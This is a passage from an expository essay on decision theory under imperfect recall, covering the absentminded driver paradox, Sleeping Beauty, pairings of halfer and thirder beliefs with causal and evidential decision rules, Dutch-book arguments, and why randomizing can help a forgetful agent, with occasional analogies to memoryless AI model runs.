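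This is highest at n = 1/4, where it is 1.375, slightly more than the 4/3 he gets by always typing Y. A planner who knew about the key would therefore tell the driver to type N with probability 1/4. If the driver follows that advice, each key is worth 5/3 at an intersection, so he has no reason to change his mind on the road, and the planning-optimal choice is again action-optimal.

The key helps because it works as a crude memory. Once the driver has typed N, the program never asks again, so his behaviour at the second intersection now depends on what he did at the first. Anyone who thinks he should type Y regardless is treating the key as a test of an answer he has already given, but it is a new option that the program's calculation left out. The test is only a weak objection to Aumann and colleagues if the driver may choose his key at random. If he has to press the same key every time,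 his choice becomes unstable again, as it is for the driver without a coin.

### The other answers of 1997

The journal *Games and Economic Behavior* published Piccione and Rubinstein's paper together with the replies in 1997. Ken Binmore's contribution had appeared a year earlier, in a volume honouring the game theorist Reinhard Selten. The table gives each position on what the driver can decide while at an intersection.

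| Position | What the driver settles at an intersection | Probability of exiting |
|---|---|---|
| Aumann and colleagues | What he does at this visit | 1/3 |
| Gilboa | What one of two agents does, with the other's behaviour given | 1/3 |
| Battigalli | What he does at this visit, and his later behaviour in places the plan would never reach | 1/3 |
| Halpern | A whole new policy, but only on first arrival | 1/3 |
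| An approach described by Lipman | A policy for this visit and all later ones | 5/9 |
| Binmore | Unclear until theorists have a good algorithmic model of the driver | Argues that a policy other than 1/3 can be reasonable |

Lipman (1997), in *More Absentmindedness*, observes that Gilboa and Aumann and colleagues make essentially the same argument, and a short calculation supports this. In Gilboa's game, as Milano and Perea describe it, chance decides which of two agents acts at the first intersection, and each agent gets the payoff of the whole trip. If the other agent continues with probability p, an agent who plans to exit gets 4 only if he is second and the other agent has continued, so his expected payoff is half of 4p. An agent who plans to continue expects 4 − 3p if he is first, and gets 1 if he is second and the car reaches him, so his expected payoff is half of 4 − 2p. The two are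 equal when p = 2/3.

The two-agent game also helps with Grove and Halpern's puzzle about the driver who would accept 4/3 in the bar but refuse it at the first exit. Lipman thinks Gilboa's argument resolves this puzzle very clearly. An agent in that game cannot be sure of being called on to act. If both agents follow the 2/3 policy, there is a 1/6 chance that the other agent comes first and exits, ending the trip with a payoff of 0. Being called rules this out, which raises the agent's expected payoff from 4/3 to 8/5. Since he is called with probability 5/6, his expected payoff beforehand is 5/6 of 8/5, or 4/3. The lone driver learns nothing from reaching an intersection, because he was certain to reach one.

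That difference is one reason Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that the game describes the driver at all. They find it hard to believe that anyone would think of himself as two selves, equally likely to be called first, each taking the other as given. They also note that the game has a second kind of equilibrium, in which one agent exits and the other continues. Its average payoff is 2, which the driver cannot achieve with any policy.

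Battigalli's *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (1997) gives the best support for the premise about control, in an example without absentmindedness. A woman may take 3 at once or enter a gamble. If she enters, chance picks left or right with equal probability, and she sees which. She can then stop with 2 or go on. If she goes on, she forgets what she saw and has to guess it. If she guesses correctly, she gets 5 for left or 6 for right. Otherwise she gets nothing. Her best plan is to enter, stop after left, go on after right, and guess "right", which gives her 4 on average.

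Now suppose she has entered and sees left. Under the re-planning rule she should go on and guess left, for a payoff of 5. Battigalli finds this advice hard to make sense of. When she guesses, she will remember her plan but not what she saw, and under the plan she gets that far only after seeing right. So she will guess that chance picked right and get nothing. If the woman is really a team of two, the member who sees left and goes on will only convince the other that chance picked right.

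Battigalli treats a plan as both a set of instructions and a person's basis for predicting her own behaviour at other times. Someone who departs from the plan can change her later behaviour only at points the plan would never reach, because arriving there shows her that she has departed. The driver has no such points, since he reaches an intersection under every plan and the two intersections look the same. Battigalli's standard therefore reduces to that of Aumann and colleagues. The argument suits a memoryless model well because, if one episode of the server model decides to restart more often, that decision leaves no trace in the next episode's prompt, and the next episode will act on the original instructions.

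How far the argument applies depends on what the agent remembers. Battigalli assumes that the decision-maker still remembers the plan, and says that a different approach is needed for one who does not. Halpern raises the related difficulty that information sets do not record what a driver knows about the policy he is following, and proposes a formal language in which a theorist can state that knowledge explicitly. Piccione and Rubinstein say that Halpern's is the only paper in the symposium to attempt to enrich the model in this way. They also agree with Binmore that the right approach will stay mysterious until theorists have satisfactory algorithmic models of the players. They fully agree with Lipman, who rejects the assumption that there is one true way to model how a forgetful agent sees its situation.

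A driver may also have only partial knowledge of where he is. Piccione and Rubinstein mention one who recognises the first intersection but, at the second, cannot tell which of the two he has reached. The decision points then no longer divide into separate groups that look the same to the driver. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* studies such variants and constructs one where the best plan is not action-optimal. Whether the two standards agree therefore depends on what the driver can tell about his location at each intersection.

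### What people do at the intersection

A developer can have a memoryless model face the same choice twice by running it twice, but this is harder to arrange with people. Huck and Müller, who published the first laboratory test in 2002, suggested that an experimenter might have to drug the participants. Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, added hypnosis and "a series of swift blows to the head" as possible methods.

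Huck and Müller instead tested Gilboa's two-agent game, which doesn't require anyone to forget. Two participants formed a team with identical payoffs. One decided at the first exit and the other at the second, but neither knew which role he had or whether his partner had already chosen. When the experimenters paired people at random, behaviour came close to the equilibrium in which both partners randomize. When the same two people played together repeatedly, they settled into one exiting and one continuing. Piccione and Rubinstein had objected that this equilibrium was out of the driver's reach. People reached it once they had a shared history to build on, which memoryless copies don't have.

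Deck and Sarangi see another problem with using pairs. A participant who exits also decides for his partner, and earlier experiments suggest that people like to leave others a chance to decide. That would make them exit less often than a lone driver.

Their own experiment used one person for each trip and tried to make that person forget. They recruited 54 students at the University of Arkansas, often in noisy places such as the student union, and gave them handheld computers. In each of 30 five-second periods, a student saw a road map with three payoffs and chose to exit or stay. In the same five seconds, the student had to match a letter for ten cents. Each map appeared twice, never in consecutive periods. The choice made the first time counted for the first exit, and the choice made the second time counted for the second exit.

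The distraction seems to have worked, though not perfectly. Afterwards the students looked at 16 maps and said which they had seen before. Of the 14 maps left after excluding the two that had appeared at the start and end, which people tend to remember, they identified 7.53 correctly on average, where guessing would give 7. The scores did not differ significantly from guessing on one statistical test, but showed a small, significant difference on another. The students also said they had seen 57 per cent of the maps, when they had seen 43 per cent.

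The table compares the share of students who exited at the first opportunity with two predictions. One is the probability of exiting in the best plan, which Aumann and colleagues would also expect at each visit. The other applies the re-planning rule to the same payoffs. For each map, the table gives the dollar payoffs at the first exit, the second exit and the end of the road.

| Map | Best plan | Re-planning rule | Students who took the first exit |
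|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 2 | 33% | 56% | 65% |
| 2, 5, 3 | 25% | 50% | 77% |
| 3, 5, 1 | 75% | 83% | 69% |
| 2, 4, 1 | 67% | 78% | 65% |
| 1, 4, 3 | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| 2, 5, 4 | 0% | 0% | 64% |

The first map is the original driver's problem with a dollar added to every payoff. On it, 22 per cent of the students stayed at both exits, and 14 per cent got home. The average student earned about $1.76, less than the $2 from always staying and well below the $2.33 expected from the best randomized plan. Deck and Sarangi reject the prediction based on the best plan for the first three maps but cannot reject it for the fourth.

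They interpret the results as evidence that people fall into the paradox, and on the first two maps the observed shares are closer to the re-planning rule. The last two maps count against that reading, because the end of the road pays so well there that staying is best by both standards, yet many students exited. The payoffs on these two maps differ by only one dollar at every point, which should not affect anyone's reasoning, but the share of early exits rose from 36 to 64 per cent. Five of the six observed shares lie between 64 and 77 per cent, while the best plan's predictions range from 0 to 75. A rough tendency to exit when the screen is busy would explain the figures about as well as either theory.

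Many students also seem to have had a settled inclination to exit or to stay, rather than choosing at random afresh at each visit. On the first map, 65 per cent exited at each showing. If every student had exited with that probability each time, independently, about 42 per cent would have exited both times and 12 per cent would have stayed both times. The actual figures were 51 and 22 per cent.

In a last phase, the students programmed a car that would make the same choice at both exits. Half of them chose the better program on all four maps. On the driver's map, 54 per cent programmed the car to stay although they had taken the first exit, and only 24 per cent ended up where their program would have taken them. The gap between plan and action is large, but the two phases differed in more than the point of view. The students had to act within five seconds with a second task on the screen,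 whereas they planned without time pressure and could choose only fixed actions. On the map with payoffs of 3, 5 and 1, where exiting is both the best fixed plan and the tempting choice on the road, 73 per cent acted as they later planned.

Levati and colleagues make the more direct comparison, since they recorded choices at both stages of the same game. The two sets of choices would match if people reasoned as Aumann and colleagues recommend, but they did not match. Levati and colleagues conclude that people who forget and cannot commit in advance are liable to depart from their own plans.

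## Beliefs about the present episode, and the decision rule each belief needs

So far the driver has estimated where he is by counting visits. Piccione and Rubinstein adopted this frequency belief, but they also found a second definition reasonable and took no firm view on which was right. Philosophers have argued over the same two beliefs since 2000, mostly in the Sleeping Beauty problem. The choice matters for the driver because he can combine either belief with either of two decision rules, and only two of the four combinations are consistent with the plan he made in the bar.

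### Sleeping Beauty

The philosopher Adam Elga published the standard version of the story in 2000. Researchers put a woman called Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and by Tuesday she has forgotten the first waking. Nothing in her room shows which day it is, and she knows the whole arrangement beforehand. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

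She may be in one of three situations: Monday after heads, Monday after tails, or Tuesday after tails. Thirders, including Elga, give each a probability of 1/3, so heads gets 1/3. Elga argues that the two wakings after tails seem exactly alike to her and belong to the same course of events, so she has no reason to think one likelier than the other. Now suppose she learns that it is Monday. The researchers don't need the coin until Monday night, so they could toss it then, and she would be judging a fair toss that hasn't happened yet. Monday after heads and Monday after tails should therefore be equally likely too. If the experiment is repeated many times, about a third of all wakings follow heads.

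In a 2001 reply, David Lewis defended the halfer position. He argued that waking teaches Beauty nothing about the coin, because she was already certain on Sunday that she would wake. She should therefore keep her Sunday confidence of 1/2 in heads and split the other half equally between the two wakings after tails. If she then learns that it is Monday, ordinary updating raises her confidence in heads to 2/3, which is hard to accept if the coin has not yet been tossed. Double halfers keep heads at 1/2 both on waking and on learning that it is Monday, but they must give up ordinary updating for evidence about what day it is.

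Philosophers have not settled the question. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, supposes that Beauty dreams. While dreaming, she assigns heads a probability of 1/2, and learning that she has been woken today lowers that probability. The argument uses only principles that followers of Lewis accept. With two further assumptions about her beliefs while dreaming, the probability becomes 1/3.

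### The two beliefs on the highway

The driver's own coin replaces the researchers' coin, because it determines whether he meets one intersection or two. If he continues with probability p, the probability that he is at the first intersection is 1/(1 + p) under the frequency belief, as in the previous section.

The halfer belief starts from whole trips. A trip that ends at the first exit has probability 1 − p and contains one visit, so all of that probability goes to the first intersection. A trip that passes the first exit has probability p and contains two visits, so each gets p/2. The first intersection then has a probability of

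(1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2.

The two beliefs agree if the driver always exits or always continues, and differ otherwise. They are 2/3 and 3/4 for a driver who continues half the time, and 3/5 and 2/3 for one who follows the best plan.

Tewolde and colleagues define both beliefs for any decision tree with one decision-maker. Under generalized thirding, the probability of being at a given decision point is the chance that the policy reaches it, divided by the average number of visits to its information set. Under generalized double halving, the probability of a whole course of events that enters the information set is its prior chance, divided by the chance that the agent enters the set. Courses of events that never enter the set have probability zero. The two definitions can differ only under absentmindedness, when some course of events enters the set more than once.

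Even then the two beliefs may agree. In the server case both runs happen whatever the model does, so both beliefs give each hour a probability of 1/2. The beliefs differ when the number of episodes depends on chance or on the model's own choices, as with a job that the scheduler retries only after a failure.

### Four combinations

Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by its effects. A driver who follows it assumes, as Aumann and colleagues do, that departing from his policy at this intersection would not change his behaviour at the other. Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what the driver should expect given that he does it. He reasons the same way at both intersections, so choosing a policy at one is evidence that he chooses it at the other. Under EDT, he therefore rates each policy as though he followed it for the whole trip.

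The frequency belief with CDT gives a continue-probability of 2/3, as the previous section showed. The halfer belief with EDT gives the same answer. The driver gives each whole trip its prior probability, and his choice of p applies to the whole trip, so continuing with probability p is worth 4p − 3p², as it was when he planned in the bar.

Now give the evidential driver the frequency belief. A trip home or to the motel contains two visits, so it has twice its prior weight, while a trip to the disastrous area keeps a single weight. Dividing by the average number of visits, 1 + p, makes a policy worth

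(8p − 6p²)/(1 + p).

This is highest, at about 1.67, when p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. The same formula gives 1.6 for the 2/3 policy.

A causal driver with the halfer belief errs in the opposite direction. Exiting now is worth 4 × p/2, or 2p. Continuing is worth (1 − p/2)(4 − 3p) + p/2, or 4 − 4.5p + 1.5p². If he has been following the best plan, exiting is worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he wants to continue. The two acts are equally good when p is (13 − √73)/6, or about 0.74, a cut-off Schwarz also derives in a footnote. In Schwarz's more detailed version of the halfer calculation, a driver at the cut-off rates certain exit and certain continuation equally, but rates any coin toss between them lower. The 0.74 policy is therefore stable only if he values a toss as the average of its two outcomes.

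| Belief | Decision rule | Probability of continuing | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | CDT | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| Halfer | EDT | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| Frequency | EDT | about 0.53 | 1.275 |
| Halfer | CDT | about 0.74 | 1.316 |

In the server case, all four combinations of belief and decision rule recommend restarting with probability 2/5. The beliefs agree in this case, so either rule leads to the best plan.

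### Why the belief and the rule have to match

The 0.53 figure comes from double counting. EDT already evaluates the driver's present choice by its effects at both intersections, and the frequency belief then counts each trip once for every intersection on it. The result is an average over visits, and the policy that maximizes it need not maximize the average over trips. Under the 2/3 policy, four trips in nine end at the motel, which has a lower payoff than the average visit, and each of these trips counts twice. Continuing less often replaces some of them with trips to the disastrous area, which have an even lower payoff but count only once.

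Beauty's bets show the same effect with simpler numbers. Suppose that at every waking she can take a bet that wins x if the coin landed tails and loses y if it landed heads. Always accepting wins 2x after tails and loses y after heads, so it is profitable on average when 2x is greater than y. A causal thirder compares (2/3)x with (1/3)y, and an evidential halfer compares (1/2)(2x) with (1/2)y, so both accept exactly the profitable bets. An evidential thirder counts the second waking twice, comparing (2/3)(2x) with (1/3)y, and so accepts whenever 4x is greater than y, including some bets that lose money on average. The Alignment Forum post *operationalizing fdt* uses these 4:1 odds to illustrate the double counting. A causal halfer ignores the second waking and refuses some profitable bets.

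Rachael Briggs turned this into a general proof in 2010, and *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) explains how it works. Suppose Beauty wakes N times in some possible world, and a bet pays X each time. An evidential halfer keeps the prior probability of that world and multiplies the payoff by N. A causal thirder counts the payoff once and multiplies the probability by N. Either way, the world contributes its prior probability times N times X. An evidential thirder multiplies by N twice, and a causal halfer doesn't multiply by N at all. Conitzer notes that, from the causal thirder's point of view, the evidential halfer makes one mistake about payoffs and another about probabilities, and the two cancel.

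The match also holds for decision trees in general. Tewolde and colleagues credit Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), and before them Piccione and Rubinstein, with the result that an agent following a planning-optimal policy never wants to change it at any information set, whether the agent combines EDT with generalized double halving or CDT with generalized thirding. Any policy the first kind of agent would keep, the second would keep too. Agents of either kind may also keep policies that aren't planning-optimal, so reconsidering a policy doesn't necessarily lead to the best one.

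Tewolde and colleagues also explain why the causal test works with the frequency belief. If the probability of one action rises slightly at every visit to an information set, the expected payoff, judged beforehand, changes at a rate equal to the average number of visits times the value a causal thirder assigns to taking that action at a single visit. For small changes, the chance that two visits both turn out differently is negligible, so the effects at separate visits add up. This is why the expression 4 − 6p appeared in both the bar and the road examples.

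The causal thirder does better still when payoffs are additive, meaning the total is the sum of what the agent earns on each occasion. Conitzer, in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, finds that in such games a causal thirder always earns the highest expected total, while halfers sometimes do not. The driver's payoffs are not additive, because exiting at the second intersection is worth 4 only if he continued at the first.

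### Betting against Beauty

Several philosophers have tried to settle which belief is right by asking which one leads to losing money. Piccione and Rubinstein gave an early argument of this kind in 1997, using an example with the structure of Sleeping Beauty. Chance picks left or right with equal probability. The decision-maker visits one information set once after left and twice after right. At each visit he may accept a bet that wins $1.10 if chance picked left and loses $1 if it picked right.

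With the halfer belief, each agreement seems to be worth $0.05 on average, so he accepts every time. He then gains $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half, an average loss of $0.45. With the frequency belief, he expects to lose $0.30 per agreement and refuses. Piccione and Rubinstein call the halfer's loss "a sort of 'money pump'", and the qualification is needed because he gains money whenever chance picks left. They also assume that he judges each agreement separately. An evidential halfer expects that if he accepts now, he will accept both times after right, so he correctly calculates the average loss of $0.45 and refuses.

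In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock described a Dutch book, a set of bets that someone accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. In Conitzer's account, a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet on Sunday that costs 15 and pays 30 if the coin lands tails. At each waking he sells her another that costs 10 and pays 20 if it landed heads. A causal halfer thinks every one of these bets is fair, and accepts them if offered a small extra payment. After heads she has paid 25 and gets back 20, and after tails, when she has bought the second bet twice, she has paid 35 and gets back 30, so she loses 5 either way. An evidential halfer refuses the second bet, because she expects to lose a total of 20 on it after tails and win only 10 after heads.

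Briggs found bets that guarantee a loss for the opposite mismatch, an evidential thirder. On Sunday Beauty takes a bet that wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails. At each waking she can take another that loses 20 on heads and wins 5 on tails. She expects to win 10 in total from the waking bets if the coin landed tails, so she weighs 2/3 of 10 against 1/3 of 20 and finds the waking bet fair. If she accepts every bet, she loses 5 whichever way the coin lands.

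An argument of this kind is fair only if the bookmaker does not rely on information that Beauty lacks. Otherwise he could guarantee that a causal thirder loses money too. On Sunday he sells her a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 on heads, and on Monday one that costs 20 and pays 30 on tails. She loses 5 whichever way the coin lands, provided he stays away on Tuesday. If he also sells her the second bet on Tuesday, she gains 5 after tails. If she knows that he comes only on Mondays, she can infer the day from his arrival, and she turns the bet down. Hitchcock's bookmaker meets the condition because he can go to sleep under the same conditions as Beauty and still know which bet to offer.

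Lewis's kind of halfer faces a further problem, which Draper and Pust pointed out in 2008. Suppose that on Sunday Beauty bets on tails at even odds, paying 15 for a return of 30. On Monday she is told what day it is, her confidence in heads becomes 2/3, and she pays 20 for a bet that returns 30 on heads. She has spent 35 and will get back only 30, however the coin lands. EDT doesn't prevent this, because she is told only once that it is Monday. A double halfer avoids the loss by refusing to pay 20.

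These arguments show which bets to avoid but are less conclusive about what to believe. Bradley and Leitgeb, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, reject Hitchcock's assumption that Beauty's confidence in heads should match the odds she finds fair. Schwarz disagrees with them in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* but offers a similar defence, that a halfer Beauty can be open to a Dutch book without being irrational. *The Sleeping Beauty Problem* (2025) objects that the whole literature confuses the money a bet pays with utility, the scale on which a rational agent's preferences can be averaged. That objection has less force in the highway problem, where Piccione and Rubinstein define the payoffs as utilities of whole trips, so the driver can compare the four combinations by their average payoffs without assuming anything about how he values bets.

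### Schwarz's case for the halfer driver

Schwarz argues that the driver's paradox exists only for thirders. In the bar, tossing a fair coin at each intersection has an expected payoff of 5/4. On the road, a driver with the frequency belief values tossing the coin at 3/2 or more, whatever she expects to do at the other intersection. Nothing relevant has happened in between, so Schwarz concludes that the calculation contains a mistake. A trader could apparently profit by buying the coin from her in the bar and selling it back to her at the first exit.

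With the halfer belief and the same policy at both intersections, Schwarz's formula reduces to 4p − 3p². Every policy then has the same value on the road as in the bar, so the driver has no reason to revise her plan. Schwarz concludes that to apply decision theory to such a case "one better be a halfer".

The result is correct, but it depends on the driver following EDT. In the last part of the draft, Schwarz tries to extend it to CDT, suggesting that the driver's prediction of her own behaviour covers both intersections, so she can't hold it fixed while she considers changing her present choice. A causal theorist can reply by using separate variables for her choice at the present intersection and her choice at the other. Schwarz considers this reply and leaves the matter open.

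A causal thirder also faces no conflict over what to do. The value she assigns to her plan rises from 4/3 to 8/5, but she keeps to the plan, much as the passenger in Aumann, Hart and Perry's example revalues a lottery ticket without learning anything unexpected. The trader's profit is doubtful too. A driver who sold her coin in the bar and then receives an offer to buy it back can tell that she is at the first exit, because she would already have received the offer by the second.

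Schwarz's other criticism of Aumann and colleagues is wrong. Schwarz writes that no policy passes their test if the first exit leads to a second motel, worth 1. But with the frequency belief, exiting is then worth (1 + 4p)/(1 + p) and continuing is worth (4 − 2p)/(1 + p). These are equal at p = 1/2, which is also the best plan, with an expected payoff of 1.75. The halfer belief with EDT again agrees with the best plan. The mismatched combinations err in the same directions as before, with the evidential thirder continuing with probability √2 − 1 (about 0.41) and the causal halfer with probability 2 − √2 (about 0.59).

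Schwarz's halfer belief has the same odd consequence as Lewis's answer. Suppose the halfer uses the coin that tells her to continue with probability 2/3, and a sign tells her that this is the first intersection. By Schwarz's formula, she should now believe that the coin has only a 1/2 chance of telling her to continue, although she hasn't tossed it yet and knows its bias. Generalized double halving does not have this consequence, so it is a better basis for the evidential case for halfers.

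EDT has one clear advantage over CDT in the driver problem, because CDT has no stable answer for a driver who cannot randomize. Under EDT, always continuing is worth 1 and always exiting is worth 0, whichever belief she holds, so she continues. Similarly, under EDT, a server model that always gives its most probable output would leave the server alone.

### Milano and Perea's driver

Milano and Perea reach the 0.53 policy through the six situations described earlier, which combine three destinations with two periods. They divide each destination's probability equally between the periods. They then rule out the one situation that cannot hold at an intersection, which gives the frequency belief. They say that their answer does not depend on accepting EDT, though an evidential thirder uses the same formula and gets the same answer.

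Their main defence is a theorem about bets. In the bar, someone offers the driver a bet on whether the trip will end safely, at home or at the motel, or in the disastrous area. At every intersection someone offers him a second bet on the same question. Under a policy p, a safe trip has prior probability p and includes the second bet twice. Write q for the probability he gives to a safe trip when he sees an intersection. Milano and Perea prove that no such pair of bets can trap him into a certain loss exactly when

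q/(1 − q) = 2p/(1 − p).

The frequency belief satisfies this condition, but the halfer belief, for which q = p, does not. In the bar, a halfer with the 2/3 policy accepts a bet that wins 1.8 if the trip ends safely and loses 3.5 if it does not. At each intersection, he accepts a bet that loses 1 if the trip ends safely and wins 2.1 if it does not. In total, he loses 0.2 on a safe trip and 1.4 on a bad one.

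But the theorem requires the driver to judge each roadside bet by itself. Milano and Perea justify this by saying that he has no immediate control over his bet at the other intersection. Yet when he chooses whether to exit, they assume that his choices at the two intersections change together. If he treated bets the same way, he would count a safe trip's roadside bet twice, and only the halfer belief, with q = p, would keep him safe. The halfer in the example would then refuse the roadside bet.

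A driver who followed Milano and Perea's policy and applied their reasoning about exits to bets would accept bets that lose overall whether or not the trip is safe. In the bar he would accept a bet that loses 2.1 on a safe trip and wins 2.5 on a bad one. On the road he would accept one that wins 1 on a safe trip and loses 4.4 on a bad one. He loses 0.1 if the trip is safe and 1.9 if it is not. The theorem therefore supports the frequency belief for a driver who reasons causally, who continues with probability 2/3.

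Milano and Perea note that updating by imaging, a method Lewis discussed, would restore the 2/3 policy. The driver moves the probability of the excluded possibility to the one most like it, the first period of the same trip, instead of rescaling all the remaining possibilities. This gives the halfer belief, and they reject it because of the theorem. They also accept an uncomfortable consequence of their view, that the driver cannot rationally commit himself to either 2/3 or 0.53. If he bound himself to 2/3 in the bar, he would regret it on the road, and binding himself to 0.53 would be irrational from the bar. Since he can foresee in the bar that 0.53 earns less per trip, this conflict seems a better reason to doubt his reasoning on the road than to doubt the value of committing.

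They also offer a second model, in which the tension disappears because the source of the uncertainty changes. At each exit the driver may have a lapse, and during a lapse he drives on regardless of what he had intended. Planning to leave takes him home if he lapses at the first exit only, and to the motel if he lapses at both. He should plan to leave if four times the probability of the first case plus the probability of the second is more than 1. Noticing an exit tells him that he does not lapse at both. His intention would have made no difference in that case, so ruling it out does not change his best choice. But this model describes a driver who sometimes lapses, while the original driver is alert at every exit and cannot tell which one it is.

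### When two wakings look different

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has exactly the same information at every waking. Conitzer drops this assumption and finds a Dutch book that works against evidential decision-makers whichever belief they hold. In Conitzer's variant, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and doesn't remember Monday on Tuesday. One fair coin toss decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's.

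If she wakes in a white room, three cases are equally likely: it is Monday and a grey room will follow, it is Monday and a black room will follow, or it is Tuesday and she was in a black room on Monday. She wakes twice in every possible course of events, at most once in a white room, so halfers and thirders agree on these probabilities. A bookmaker offers her two bets.

| Bet | When he offers it | Cost | Payout |
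|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Once, before the experiment | 20 | 42 if Tuesday's room is grey |
| 2 | At every waking in a white or black room | 24 | 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour |

She accepts the first bet, which is worth 21 on average. The second has a 2/3 chance of paying 33 when she sees white. A causal decision-maker values it at 22 and refuses to pay 24. An evidential decision-maker reasons that the black room poses the same problem with the colours exchanged, so if she accepts in one room she accepts in the other. She counts a 2/3 chance of winning 9 twice against a 1/3 chance of losing 24, expects a net gain of 12 − 8 = 4, and accepts the bet in both rooms. If Tuesday's room is grey, she pays 44 in total and gets 42. If it is the opposite colour, she pays 68 and gets 66. She loses 2 in every case, even though she knows the bookmaker's whole scheme and he knows nothing that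 she doesn't.

Before the experiment, always accepting the second bet loses 3 on average, so a planner would rule it out. Her mistake comes from a biased sample. In the white room, she credits her choice with what she would do in the black room, but seeing white has already excluded the one case in which accepting in black costs her money. Her halfer belief offsets this kind of extra credit in the standard story, but it can't here because the white and black rooms, though alike, are distinguishable.

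Beauty can escape the Dutch book by assuming that her choice in a white room is evidence only about white rooms. Tewolde and colleagues build this limit into their definition of EDT, which is why their matched pairs hold even when an agent has several information sets. Conitzer finds the limit hard to defend as a view about evidence. If we see Kim treat a person on her left kindly, we expect her to also be kind to people on her right, unless we know of some relevant difference. Likewise, the colour of the room has no bearing on the bet, so Beauty has no good reason to expect that she would choose differently in a room of the other colour. The Dutch book still works if she is only 99 per cent confident that she would choose alike in both rooms.

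Colour also causes a problem for halfers. Michael Titelbaum's Technicolor Beauty adds to the original story a second coin, which decides whether Beauty sees red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday or the reverse. Under the standard method for calculating halfer beliefs, she gives heads a probability of 1/3 as soon as she sees either colour, although the colour is not evidence about the first coin. Some halfers reject that method, but in Conitzer's variant their alternative still gives 1/3 to each of the three cases, so it does not avoid the Dutch book.

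Conitzer's last version removes the forgetting. Two Beauties who reason the same way are assigned to different rooms, one white and one black. They share a bank account, want the same thing and cannot communicate, and they still accept the losing bets if they are evidential decision-makers. Two copies of a model fit this description well. If one receives a prompt marked "ticket A" and the other receives the same prompt marked "ticket B", each has its own information set, and neither the frequency belief nor the halfer belief corrects for the evidence that one copy's choice gives about the other's.

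CDT with the frequency belief avoids this trap, but its agreement with the best plan depends on how much the agent's choices affect each occasion. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study how far a change of belief can extend that agreement to Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it foresaw that the agent would take that box and leave a second one. An agent following CDT normally takes both. But if she suspects that she is a simulation the predictor is running to make its forecast, she may take only the closed box, because in a simulation, that choice would cause the predictor to fill it.

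## Why a forgetful agent may do better by randomizing

The driver's best plan, to continue with probability 2/3, requires him to toss a coin again at each intersection. Tossing one coin in the bar and obeying it for the whole trip would not help him. If heads means "always continue", worth 1, and tails means "always exit", worth 0, a fair coin gives him an average of 1/2. Biasing the coin towards heads raises the average, but never above the 1 he would get by always continuing.

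### One toss at the start, or a fresh toss at every visit

A pure strategy names one fixed action at each information set. A mixed strategy is a lottery over pure strategies, which the agent draws once, at the start. Piccione and Rubinstein explain why a mixed strategy never beats the best pure strategy. The mixed strategy's expected payoff is the average of the pure strategies' payoffs, weighted by their chances of being drawn, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. This holds whether or not the agent is forgetful.

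The argument does not apply to a policy that uses a new toss at every visit, because the tosses can produce a sequence of actions that no pure strategy can. For the driver, that sequence is to continue and then exit.

As Piccione and Rubinstein state John Isbell's 1957 result, if a decision problem has no absentmindedness, then for every policy there is a pure strategy with at least as high a payoff. A policy can therefore beat every pure strategy only if the problem has absentmindedness. The proof takes one information set at a time. If no path passes through the set twice, each path's probability includes at most one of the action probabilities there, so the expected payoff is a weighted sum of those probabilities plus a constant. The agent loses nothing by giving all the probability to the action with the largest weight. Doing this at every information set turns the policy into a pure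 strategy that is at least as good.

Forgetting alone is therefore not a reason to randomize. The footballer who forgets her first pick before she makes the second has imperfect recall but is not absentminded. If she picks left with probability x the first time and y the second time, her picks agree with probability

xy + (1 − x)(1 − y).

Tossing a fair coin each time makes them agree half the time, whereas "left, then left" makes them agree every time. (A goalkeeper who studied her habits would give her a separate reason to be unpredictable. Isbell's result concerns an agent with no opponent.)

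Piccione and Rubinstein also prove a converse. In any decision tree with absentmindedness, the agent can reach some end point only by taking two different actions in the same information set. If that end point is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0, every pure strategy earns 0, and every policy that gives each action some probability earns more. Because the theorist chooses the payoffs, the converse shows that randomizing can help an absentminded agent, but not that it always does.

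### The shape of the payoff

Tewolde and colleagues explain that the expected payoff is a polynomial in the agent's choice probabilities. If a path visits the same information set twice, the polynomial can contain the square of a probability, as in the server case, and a thousand visits can produce the thousandth power.

Without absentmindedness, the expected payoff is linear in each choice probability when the others stay fixed, so it reaches its maximum at 0 or 1, where the agent always takes the same action. The driver's payoff, 4p − 3p², peaks at p = 2/3. A payoff can have such a peak between 0 and 1 only if it contains p to a power of at least two, which requires the agent to face the same decision at least twice on one path.

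Some curves are still highest at an end. In Piccione and Rubinstein's example with two indistinguishable left-or-right choices and a final one, write a for the probability of going left at the repeated choice and b for the probability of going left at the end. The expected payoff is

a²b + 3a(1 − a)(1 − b).

If the agent always goes right at the end, its best strategy at the repeated choice is to flip a fair coin, which earns 3/4. Always going left earns 1, so the best plan doesn't require randomizing. Randomizing is also unnecessary when the payoffs of separate runs add up, because the total is then linear in the choice probability, however many runs there are.

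Tewolde and colleagues show that the correspondence also works in reverse, so any polynomial in the choice probabilities is the expected payoff of some decision tree. Some trees that are easy to write down have best policies with irrational probabilities, which no finite number of fair coin tosses can reproduce exactly.

### One report from many runs

The value of randomizing is easiest to see where the runs have to do different things. Suppose a scheduler starts N copies of a memoryless model with the same prompt, and each copy can either send a report or not. Exactly one report is worth 1. No report is worth 0, and so are two or more, because the recipient discards duplicates as errors. Both pure strategies score 0 whenever N is at least 2, since either every copy sends the report or none does.

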